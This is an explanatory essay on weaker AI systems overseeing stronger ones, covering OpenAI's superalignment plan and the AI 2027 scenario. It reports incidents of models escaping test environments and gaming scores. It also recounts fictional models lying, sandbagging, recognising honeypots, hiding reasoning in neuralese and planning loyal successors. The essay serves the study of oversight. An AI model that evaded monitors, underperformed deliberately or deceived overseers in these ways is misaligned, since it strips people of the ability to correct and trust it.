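# Weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in superalignment plans and takeover stories

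## What it means for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research about supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Oversight includes training a system, judging its work and watching what it does, and the overseer may be a person or another AI. For a long time, people did nearly all of this themselves by labelling examples, reading outputs and correcting the mistakes they found. This works well enough while a person can tell a good output from a bad one and has time to check.

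Researchers at the companies that build the most capable models already have too little time to check all the work their AI systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, research staff at the company, which makes ChatGPT, were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. By the autumn the figure had reached 5.7 per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Nobody can read that much work every day and also do their own job. The work may also become harder to understand. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises the prospect of AI systems writing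 millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, which would make it very hard to tell whether those systems were acting as intended.

The obvious remedy is to have AI systems do part of the checking. But people have to trust the checker, and the systems they have most reason to trust tend to be older or smaller than the one being checked. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. It adds that the process can repeat, with each stronger model becoming the trusted overseer of the next once a trusted model has helped to align and check it. OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan relied on this repeated process, called bootstrapping, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, follows a fictional company that tries it and loses control.

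Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines a model as misaligned when its goals differ from those its developer intended. Such a model need not mean any harm. It may flatter its users, for example, only because it learned to please whoever grades it. An adversarially misaligned model knowingly works against its developer to pursue its own goals, and if it does so covertly, it is scheming. The difference matters a lot to an overseer. Careless errors occur whether or not anyone is checking, so checking some of the work will find some of them, but a scheming model can save its bad behaviour for work that nobody checks.

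### Teaching, watching and judging research

An AI overseer can have three different jobs. One is to supply the training signal, meaning the labels, scores or example answers from which the stronger system learns. In Anthropic's experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) attempted to write ideal answers, and a model with four billion parameters trained on them. The researchers then tested whether the larger model had surpassed the smaller one or only matched it.

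An overseer can also act as a monitor, reading a system's outputs or reasoning while it works and flagging what looks suspicious. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

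Much of what a monitor reads is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. A fairly weak monitor can recognise a stated intention to cheat, but it may be no help against a model that leaves this unstated and hides the cheating inside a technically difficult step.

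The remaining job is to judge research, especially research on how to align the next model. In Anthropic's experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for better ways of teaching a strong model with a weak one. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. This trick can raise a score without revealing anything about weak teachers. The people running the experiment caught it and disqualified the entry, but they were dealing with an objective score and a simple trick.

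*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. As a result, a safety assessment can contain unnoticed errors even when no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

A weak overseer may manage one of these jobs and fail at another, partly because some tolerate more error than others. A teacher that is often wrong can still be useful, since its student learns from patterns across thousands of examples and may not pick up every mistake. A monitor that misses the one time a model copies itself to an outside server has failed, even if its average accuracy is high. In research, errors can surface late, because a mistaken conclusion about how to align models shapes the next model, and that model may be the one that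 later checks the work.

Doing research and overseeing it also take different skills. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, most of them in biology, in which research groups had agents repair or rewrite scientific programs. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. An overseer of research needs that judgment far more than the ability to finish tasks quickly.

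### Why anyone would choose the weaker overseer

The usual proposals have a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model, although the most capable model available, or a second copy of the supervised model, would seem the natural choice if an overseer needs understanding. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framing in which the powerful model is "untrusted" and the judge who oversees it, whether a person or a weaker model, is "trusted".

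There are two main reasons to trust the weaker model. People know it better, having tested it for longer and seen it in ordinary use. It is also probably less able to scheme. A schemer has to hide its misalignment, which takes skill: it must work out when someone is watching, behave well then, and keep its story straight. Even noticing a test takes ability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* observes that test environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. A good test result from an older model is therefore somewhat easier to take at face value. (The distortion can run in an unexpected direction. In one study OpenAI found that models much given to reasoning about what a test was for respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests.)

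Calling the older model "trusted" thus means roughly that, if its goals were wrong, it would probably lack the skill to act on them without someone noticing. Nobody has proved that its goals are right, or can test it in every possible situation to find out.

This argument becomes less convincing as bootstrapping continues. It applies to the first overseer in the chain, which may be too limited to scheme. After a few rounds, the trusted model is itself highly capable, and weak only compared with its successor. Trust then has to rest on the quality of the earlier checks, because the model may now be able to scheme.

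A weaker overseer understands less of what the strong model does. A second copy of the strong model could follow everything the first one does, but if the first has bad goals, the copy very likely has them too. A weaker, different model is less likely to share those goals but more likely to miss something important. Recchia and colleagues describe a related difficulty they call a dependency trap, in which people most want AI help where expert judgment is unreliable or hard to get, but need that same judgment to tell whether the help is any good. They also expect overseers who believe a system is more knowledgeable than they are to defer to it too much. Automation bias (assuming that a machine's answer is right) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) both encourage this. Recchia and colleagues are discussing human judges, whereas a weaker AI judge might defer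 simply because it cannot follow the argument.

### Measuring the capability gap

How much this matters depends on the capability gap, which is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. Researchers commonly measure this gap in two ways.

Elo points come from chess. Players gain points by winning and lose them by losing, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a game between them. Engels and colleagues apply the standard formula to contests between an overseer with rating $E_G$ and a system trying to evade it with rating $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning is

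$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 100 points behind wins about 36 percent of the time, one 200 points behind about 24 percent, and one 400 points behind about 9 percent. The 400 in the formula is an arbitrary convention from chess.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. They call this an imperfect proxy, since votes may reflect what people like as much as what a model can do. The formula that converts a rating gap into odds applies to ratings earned in the contest itself, so a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena does not mean that an overseer has a 1-in-11 chance of winning. How general ability carries over into skill at oversight has to be measured for each task.

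A capability index works more like an IQ score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The scale has no top score, and only differences between models are meaningful. These differences do not convert into odds of winning.

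Suppose that GPT-5 had to oversee GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 and which scores 161.1, 11 points higher than GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the best available models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that pace GPT-5 would be overseeing a system a little over nine months ahead of it. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that still holds, GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks four to five times as long as GPT-5 can.

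GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.7, only 2.4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and the margins of error of the two scores overlap. The index can barely register a step that small, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep each link of a chain short. An overseer that nobody replaces also falls another 14 points behind each year, or 16.4 by OpenAI's in-house version of the index, as iXBT reports.

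Any single score also averages over very uneven abilities. In the November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Two models with the same index score could differ by as much in their ability to spot a hidden flaw in a program, and that ability would matter more for oversight than the score.

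### What the case for oversight turns on

Whether a chain of AI overseers can work depends on how large a capability gap each overseer can bridge, whether it can tell good work from work that only looks good, and whether it stays loyal to the people who deployed it.

How wide a gap in ability an overseer can handle probably depends on what the stronger system is doing. An overseer might cope with a wide gap if the stronger system cooperates, but only a narrow one if it does not. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models of unequal ability, examines whether stronger models actively exploit the limits of their weaker supervisors.

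It is hard to tell good work from work that only looks good, even when the AI that produced it isn't trying to deceive anyone. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix. Anthropic suspects that once AI systems can easily produce and test ideas, evaluating the results could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. It also warns of an "alien science" whose methods people can no longer follow.

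An AI monitor might collude with the system it watches and not report what it sees. It might also miss the same things that system misses, simply because developers built the two alike. Neither failure raises an alarm, so they look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A developer's plan shows what the developer intends and, on a close reading, what would have to be true for the plan to succeed. A scenario such as *AI 2027* can show that a failure is coherent from one step to the next, but not how probable it is. Formal models, including the one that Engels and colleagues built on Elo ratings, work out what follows from stated assumptions about how skill at oversight grows with general ability. Experiments measure how today's models behave under controlled conditions, as stand-ins for stronger models that do not exist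 yet. Company practice shows how overseers deal with real systems, but only where the company has thought to look. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The escape began during internal cybersecurity evaluations, for which, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

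## The 2023 superalignment plan and what it assumes

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make a superintelligence (an AI system vastly smarter than people) follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control such a system and said that one could arrive within the decade. Its main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This method stops working once the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

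The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and leave most of the work of aligning a superintelligence to it. Leike explained the plan the same month in a podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The bootstrapping would start with the first automated researcher working out how to align a somewhat better version of itself. Leike thought the eventual solution might involve formal verification or learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees, but he did not know what it would look like and doubted that anyone did.

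### Training the researcher and checking it

OpenAI said the plan would rely on a scalable training method, validation of the resulting model, and a stress test of the whole process.

For training, OpenAI proposed that AI systems help people with the grading. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code and another critiques it. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can usually confirm one once a critique points it out. Even with this help, people would be unable to grade some tasks, so the team also wanted to know how a model trained on problems that people can grade behaves on problems that they can't. It soon tested this by having a weak model train a strong one.

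Validation had to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that only pretends to. Leike wanted to use tests that play no part in training, because a model trained on a test may simply learn to pass it. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations. As a cross-check, Leike also suggested training one model with AI-assisted grading and another by generalisation from easy problems, then comparing their answers.

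To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods caught them. Leike wanted to learn how much effort it takes to produce a model that lies consistently enough to pass every check, and so how close ordinary models might be to that. He wasn't interested in repairing the misaligned models. They would be trained to lie for a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, because a model trained to copy itself out of the company might actually do it.

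OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. Leike said this covered hardware OpenAI could already use or had on order, so the pledge would not automatically grow as the company bought more. The team had about 20 people, and he thought it unlikely to pass 100 because most of the workforce would be AI.

Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. The researcher would then have one year to solve the part of the problem that no human knew how to solve.

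OpenAI put some of its largest doubts in footnotes. In one, it warns that some of its assumptions could break down in future, including that models will generalise favourably once in use and that they can't detect and undermine supervision during training. If a model can undermine its own training, good scores no longer show that the training worked, and this problem carries over to every later stage. In another footnote, OpenAI says it will count the alignment problem as solved only if it can convince the machine learning and safety community that it is. If the team fell short of very high confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately".

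The announcement does not commit OpenAI to stopping in that case. When Filan asked what would happen, Leike said the team would have to tell the public, and the rest would depend on the state of the world. He worried most about an ambiguous case, in which a model is probably aligned, a few experts remain uneasy, and each week of delay costs the company a lot of money.

### Why a human-level researcher should be easier to align

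Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. One of his main reasons was that the goal had become more modest. People would only have to align an AI researcher about as smart as themselves, on a fairly narrow range of work, rather than a superintelligence that had to be safe at everything. The AI researcher also wouldn't have to compete in a market, where a chatbot loses customers if making it safer makes it less capable. A company could still use a less capable alignment researcher, because its only alternative would be to hire more people.

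The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a tidier form of the argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research as well as the best humans, so building a safe researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it may be a good deal easier. The logic seems right to me without any assumption about how AI works, but it sets only an upper limit on the difficulty. Someone could accept it and still believe that nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting the first trustworthy researcher. Carlsmith mentions that view but doubts it, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

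Leike's other main reason was that evaluating research is easier than doing it. Choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one, and peer review takes far less effort than the research under review. He thought the same held for alignment research, even though experts in the field disagree about which directions are promising.

How much easier it has to be depends on how much work the AI takes over. Leike spoke of automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, to multiply research output a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Suppose that AI does a share $f$ of the tasks, and that checking a task takes a person a fraction $c$ of the time needed to do it. Output per hour of human work then rises by a factor of

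$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + fc}$$

Automating 99.9 percent of the tasks gives the full thousandfold gain only if checking takes no time. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the gain is just under tenfold, and further automation barely helps. Evaluation could therefore be much easier than generation and still eliminate nearly all the gain. To get the larger gains, people would have to leave most of the checking to AI or check only a small random sample, and Leike expected to do some of both.

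Filan warned that if people hand over the checking, they might reward critiques that merely sound good to them, use the resulting critic to train a better one, and end up with a system expert at sounding good. Leike agreed that this was a key open problem and described a way to measure part of it. Researchers take a good piece of work and plant a subtle flaw in a copy. They train one version of a model to tell the two apart, have another version write a critique, and compare how often each catches the flaw. If the critic does much worse, the model can detect problems that it isn't reporting. The comparison can't reveal a flaw that both versions miss.

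### The same plan during an intelligence explosion

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the superalignment team, described a faster version in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that the field might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems in less than a year. Leike also thought a rapid takeoff was reasonably likely. Both men saw this as a reason to automate alignment research, since human researchers could never keep up.

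Aschenbrenner did not think that aligning a human-level system would be enough, because by the time an AI matched human researchers at whatever it did worst, it would be far ahead of them at other things. The people aligning it would be like a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. He expected evaluation to help only so far, since GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not have reliably caught GPT-4 misbehaving. He thought AI assistants might help people review a million lines of code, but he was less hopeful about work that is different in kind from what the supervisors know, such as a model inventing quantum physics when they know only Newtonian physics.

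If people could nonetheless trust these first systems, they would have millions of automated researchers to align the next ones. But a decade's worth of new designs might arrive within months, and the resulting models would probably no longer reason in readable English. Aschenbrenner wanted extremely high confidence in the alignment methods before each further tenfold step.

He doubted a company would get such clear evidence. In his example, researchers catch a model misbehaving in a test and adjust the training until the behaviour disappears. The automated researchers report that the alignment scores look good. Nobody fully understands why, but a rival country has just stolen the model, so the company decides it will probably be fine.

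Aschenbrenner expected some failures, so he proposed further defences, including computers cut off from outside networks and weaker, trusted models that monitor the stronger ones. The monitoring might use as much compute as the models being monitored. He was optimistic about the technical problem but frightened of the management problem. He called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", but said it might be the only one available.

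### What would have to be true

Both versions work only if each generation is close enough to the last for the older one to judge the newer. In Leike's account, this is partly because large training runs take months, so an automated researcher would have months to work before a much stronger model arrived. An intelligence explosion would weaken that protection because far more progress would happen between runs. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how large a gap between generations would be too large.

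People have to check both the automated researcher and its work. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, an employer who knows that an engineer is honest only has to review the code for ordinary mistakes, while one who suspects sabotage has to look much harder. The plan is most likely to fail when people can neither understand what the automated researcher has done nor tell what it is trying to do.

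The plan also depends on the AI systems that do the checking to report what they find. OpenAI intended to use AI to critique other models, search for bad behaviour and examine internal computations, so a group of systems that covered for one another could defeat several safeguards at once. The announcement does not discuss this, although the footnote about undermining supervision comes close. Leike's comparison of detection with critique offers some protection if somebody runs it on the right flaws, since training a model to detect flaws might draw out knowledge that it would not otherwise report.

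Finally, alignment research has to keep up with research that makes AI more capable, or companies have to wait for it. Leike argued that automation would favour alignment even if it helped both fields equally, because the alignment community is so much smaller. This argument seems doubtful once AI does nearly all the work, because the number of human researchers then matters less than how much compute each field receives, which the company's managers decide.

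### The strategy after the team

The superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left, according to Dataconomy. In September 2024, OpenAI set up a "mission alignment" team, whose duties included explaining the company's goals to the public and its own staff. OpenAI also has an Alignment Oversight team, whose subject is closer to that of the superalignment team. The job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes long-term research on supervising more intelligent systems, as well as practical tools for reviewing code and monitoring coding agents.

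OpenAI kept the strategy after the superalignment team was disbanded. In 2026 it listed an automated AI researcher among its three main goals, with a target date of March 2028, eight months after the superalignment deadline. The company reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. The emphasis has changed since 2023, when Leike expected others to automate ordinary machine learning work and saw his own team's task as automating work on the questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would most improve oversight. A general AI researcher can speed up either kind of work.

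OpenAI's leaders have also become more openly worried. The company concedes that it does not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely with aligned systems. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then the company depends on testing and monitoring, and he reports that it can rely less and less on reading models' chains of thought. He believes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

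Pachocki nevertheless sees a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them as a defence against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. In 2023, Leike had similarly called his own plan "somewhat crazy" and also the best one available. The circularity is not necessarily a flaw if each system is trustworthy enough to help with the next, but developers have to establish that it is.

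After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI showed that it can pause by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But a pause on one kind of model does not necessarily slow the whole company. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to its most advanced models by a further 59 percent in a week, and OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop.

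Leike now works at Anthropic, where he has restated the plan with more confidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. He considers such a model "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of his colleagues' research code, and newer models had scored much better than their predecessors in automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. He adds that this is an easier version of the alignment problem, because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

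Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his group spent much of 2025 on them. He proposes starting with what people can measure. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took roughly this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set automated researchers to work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods the automated researchers found significantly reduced the failures they targeted. This is real alignment research, but it benefits from existing benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for whether a superintelligence is safe.

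### Whether a useful researcher is already dangerous

Filan put the strongest objection to Leike. An AI researcher good enough to solve alignment would have to be creative, able to plan, and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and a system with those traits could also deceive its overseers. Filan wondered what would be left for such a system to solve if people could already align it. If they can't align it, they shouldn't rely on its research.

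Carlsmith discusses a stronger form of the worry, that any AI able to do science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. On this view, such work requires a system that understands its own situation and plans towards long-term goals, and such a system will eventually notice that its goals differ from those of its makers. Alignment research might add to the risk because it involves human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith accepts that these topics carry some extra risk, but replies that the training data of the most capable models already covers them.

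Leike answered that models need not develop useful and dangerous skills at the same time. A model could suggest the next experiment, or interpret a set of results, without pursuing any goal beyond that task. People could then combine many of these tasks into a research programme. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike agreed that the model would need this context, but thought people could reward each suggestion on its merits without training the model to pursue a result years away.

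Carlsmith adds a reason to expect at least some useful period before disaster. An AI system that seized control would probably have to solve the alignment problem itself to keep its successors loyal. Systems capable of takeover should therefore also be capable of alignment research, so the research ability probably comes no later than the ability to take over, but the interval between them could be very short.

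Leike called the order in which skills arrive an empirical question and proposed measuring both how good models are at escaping and how much they help with research. The evidence from 2026 is uncomfortable because skill at breaking into and out of computer systems seems to have arrived before the ability to run a research programme. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The same week, the company described its automated researcher as an intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Developers have also been giving agents longer assignments, which weakens the hope of keeping every task small.

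A model that can escape may not try to, and Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming. But the plan can no longer assume that its automated researcher is too limited to do harm.

Carlsmith also considers getting useful research out of a system that may be scheming. People would have to contain it, stop it from deliberately underperforming, and accept only work they could check thoroughly. He expects this to go better for experiments than for conceptual arguments that nobody can test. He finds the idea frightening and would use it only until people learn how to rule out scheming in later models. Even that would require checks good enough to catch deliberate sabotage by a researcher as able as the best humans.

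## How oversight fails in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that needs such checks and doesn't have them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario. He and his co-authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they discarded many drafts before they had one they found plausible. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads the world in AI and uses its best models mainly for AI research, so each model does much of the work of building the next.

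Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, Agent-3 in March, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November. A document called the Spec sets out the goals and rules that OpenBrain wants its models to follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues count a model as aligned only if it has adopted those goals and rules as its own. A model that obeys the Spec because obedience serves some other goal is misaligned, however well it behaves.

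### OpenBrain follows the 2023 plan

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team sets out to align Agent-3. An appendix to the scenario calls the team's method the "Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook", meaning OpenAI's superalignment plan. The team plans to align Agent-3 with existing techniques, verify the result while monitoring the model, and then use Agent-3 to work out how to align the next model.

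The alignment step partly succeeds. Agent-3 is not scheming against OpenBrain, but it tries to do what looks good to the company, which isn't always what is good. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to the order of its training. OpenBrain first succeeds in training the model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then trains the model on long, difficult tasks, including research challenges in which a thousand copies work together and score higher for more impressive results. Under this pressure the model's idea of honesty loosens, until it no longer considers a convenient turn of phrase a lie. Habits that began as ways of being helpful, such as flattering people and gathering resources, become goals in themselves.

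The staff see some of Agent-3's dishonesty. It tells white lies, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Early on, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. It passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can recognise a dishonest answer and train against it, but it still tells people what they want to hear about politics and philosophy.

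Verification is therefore inconclusive. Agent-3's behaviour fits three hypotheses: it has internalised the Spec, it will act differently once its circumstances change, or it is plotting and waiting for its chance. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because Agent-3 would pass them in all three cases.

Most people who know about Agent-3 assume it is aligned because they have no specific evidence that it isn't, and OpenBrain starts using it to align its successor. The company's general attitude is that its techniques seem to work and that anyone who disagrees should prove it. This is a large departure from the 2023 plan, in which validation was supposed to give people a reason to trust a model. OpenBrain mistakes the lack of evidence of misalignment for such a reason, five months before any of its models begins to scheme.

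### Agent-2 supervises Agent-3

People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain gives much of the supervision to Agent-2, which can read everything. This keeps the human monitors' workload manageable but widens the intellectual gap between supervisor and supervised. When Agent-2 first appeared, it was nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its judgment about which research to pursue only matched that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

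Some of Agent-2's methods require little understanding. If an experiment involves calculations Agent-2 can't follow, it can ask Agent-3 to do them, wipe Agent-3's memory, and ask again with the task presented as an abstract puzzle. If the answers differ, Agent-2 reports this to a person. It can also show Agent-3 the same plan twice, attributing it first to OpenBrain and then to a competitor, to see whether Agent-3's verdict changes. These tests are good at exposing a model that adjusts its answer to its audience. They would miss an error that Agent-3 makes every time, and they work badly for research questions that even an honest researcher might answer differently the second time.

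Agent-2 and other weak models also read Agent-3's output for obvious sabotage, such as a backdoor in a program that would let Agent-3 escape. They have less success with its reasoning, because OpenBrain's models have not had to think in words since March. A language model normally produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a long chain of reasoning has to pass through those tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits of information. Agent-3 can instead feed its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, straight back into itself, which can carry over a thousand times more information per step. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese".

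A monitor can't read a model's chain of thought if the model thinks in neuralese, which consists of numbers rather than words. People have to ask Agent-3 to summarise its own thoughts, or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools. Much of the story depends on neuralese, but AI 2027 treats its arrival as uncertain. It said in 2025 that no leading company was known to have built neuralese into its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. It also lists substitutes with similar effects, such as artificial languages that people can't easily read. But if the first AI systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, AI 2027 predicts that misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

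### Why Agent-3 cannot align its successor

Agent-3 more or less tries to align Agent-4 to the Spec. It fails for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's employees failed with Agent-3. It can't tell which alignment methods have worked, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. OpenBrain also trained Agent-3 on a lot of capabilities research and very little alignment research, which is harder to train for. In footnotes, the AI Futures Project adds that Agent-3 has absorbed the company's optimism because its training implicitly rewarded agreement with the official view.

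The human researchers can't make up for this. About ten people with access to Agent-4 work on alignment, and although Agent-3 can quickly code any experiment they propose, somebody has to judge the results. They can't rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, and relying on it too much is partly how they got into trouble. Bowkis and colleagues warned of this kind of unintended failure.

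Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets much more intense training. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade its work and behaviour, and the grades shape how it develops. But outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders can't tell honest claims from claims that only look honest. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, so Agent-4 comes to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI. It regards everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might regard regulations.

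As Agent-4 improves, its neuralese becomes as unreadable to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, and it learns exactly how to look good to Agent-3. OpenBrain is left hoping that Agent-4 can oversee itself, but Agent-4's goals drift further as training continues. The AI Futures Project concedes that a more careful arrangement than OpenBrain's might have solved the problem of who oversees the overseers.

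The result is the first adversarially misaligned model in the chain. The authors treat its 300,000 copies as a single actor, because the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, which happens all the time, but the collective wants to survive and gain influence. (The authors stress that they are guessing about these goals, and think it quite plausible that such a system would care about people to some extent.)

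Agent-4 sees no need to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps appearing aligned, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. It does most of its assigned work properly, since OpenBrain would notice and correct a model that stopped being useful. It holds back only on research that might get it replaced by a system it does not control, and on the small part of alignment research that might solve alignment or expose Agent-4.

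### Agent-3 raises the alarm

Agent-3, the weaker overseer, does catch Agent-4, but not with the tests designed for that. OpenBrain has put Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4's alignment, partly with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. These tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 doesn't correct for this because it isn't thinking very carefully about how to give people an accurate picture.

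Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 raises suspicion because it improves their performance on some alignment tasks, when noise should normally make a model slightly worse at everything. A natural explanation is that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to underperform deliberately, and that the noise disrupts this effort more than it disrupts the work itself. The result is informative only because performance on most other tasks does not improve. Agent-4 had expected a test like this and had also underperformed on some unrelated tasks, hoping that OpenBrain would use them for comparison, but it picked the wrong ones. If it had guessed correctly, the improvement would have appeared on both sets of tasks and looked like a harmless quirk.

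More evidence comes from probes, tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of particular thoughts. OpenBrain trained them on many examples of bad behaviour, and they now suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Some of this is innocent, since Agent-4's alignment research requires it to think about these topics. But the probes also fire while it works on unrelated tasks.

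The probes give false alarms, however, and Agent-4 does so much work that even a very accurate probe would give many. Suppose each of the 300,000 copies completes 100 tasks a day and a probe wrongly flags one task in 10,000. That makes 3,000 false alarms a day, or about 300 for each of OpenBrain's ten or so alignment researchers. To know whether an alarm was real, the researchers would have to understand what Agent-4 was thinking, which is what they were using the probe to find out.

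The most worried researchers combine these findings with experiments on models they deliberately misaligned. Those experiments show that an adversarial model would stay adversarial through OpenBrain's training and that the company couldn't tell. Agent-4's good test results therefore provide little reassurance. The evidence that Agent-4 itself is adversarial comes from the noise and the probes, not from these experiments.

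Their colleagues reply that both kinds of evidence are prone to false positives, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure data centre. The point about false positives is reasonable, but the point about monitoring is weak, because Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and the dispute is about whether Agent-3 can still understand what it is watching.

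OpenBrain may also have been lucky to find anything. The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that scheming like this would go undetected, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research. The project is unsure how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to looking, and how much Agent-4 would have to do to make its successor loyal. In the story, Agent-4 underperforms on some tasks and lies about some of its research, but a real system might need to do very little of either, which would leave less to find.

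### What a monitoring budget buys

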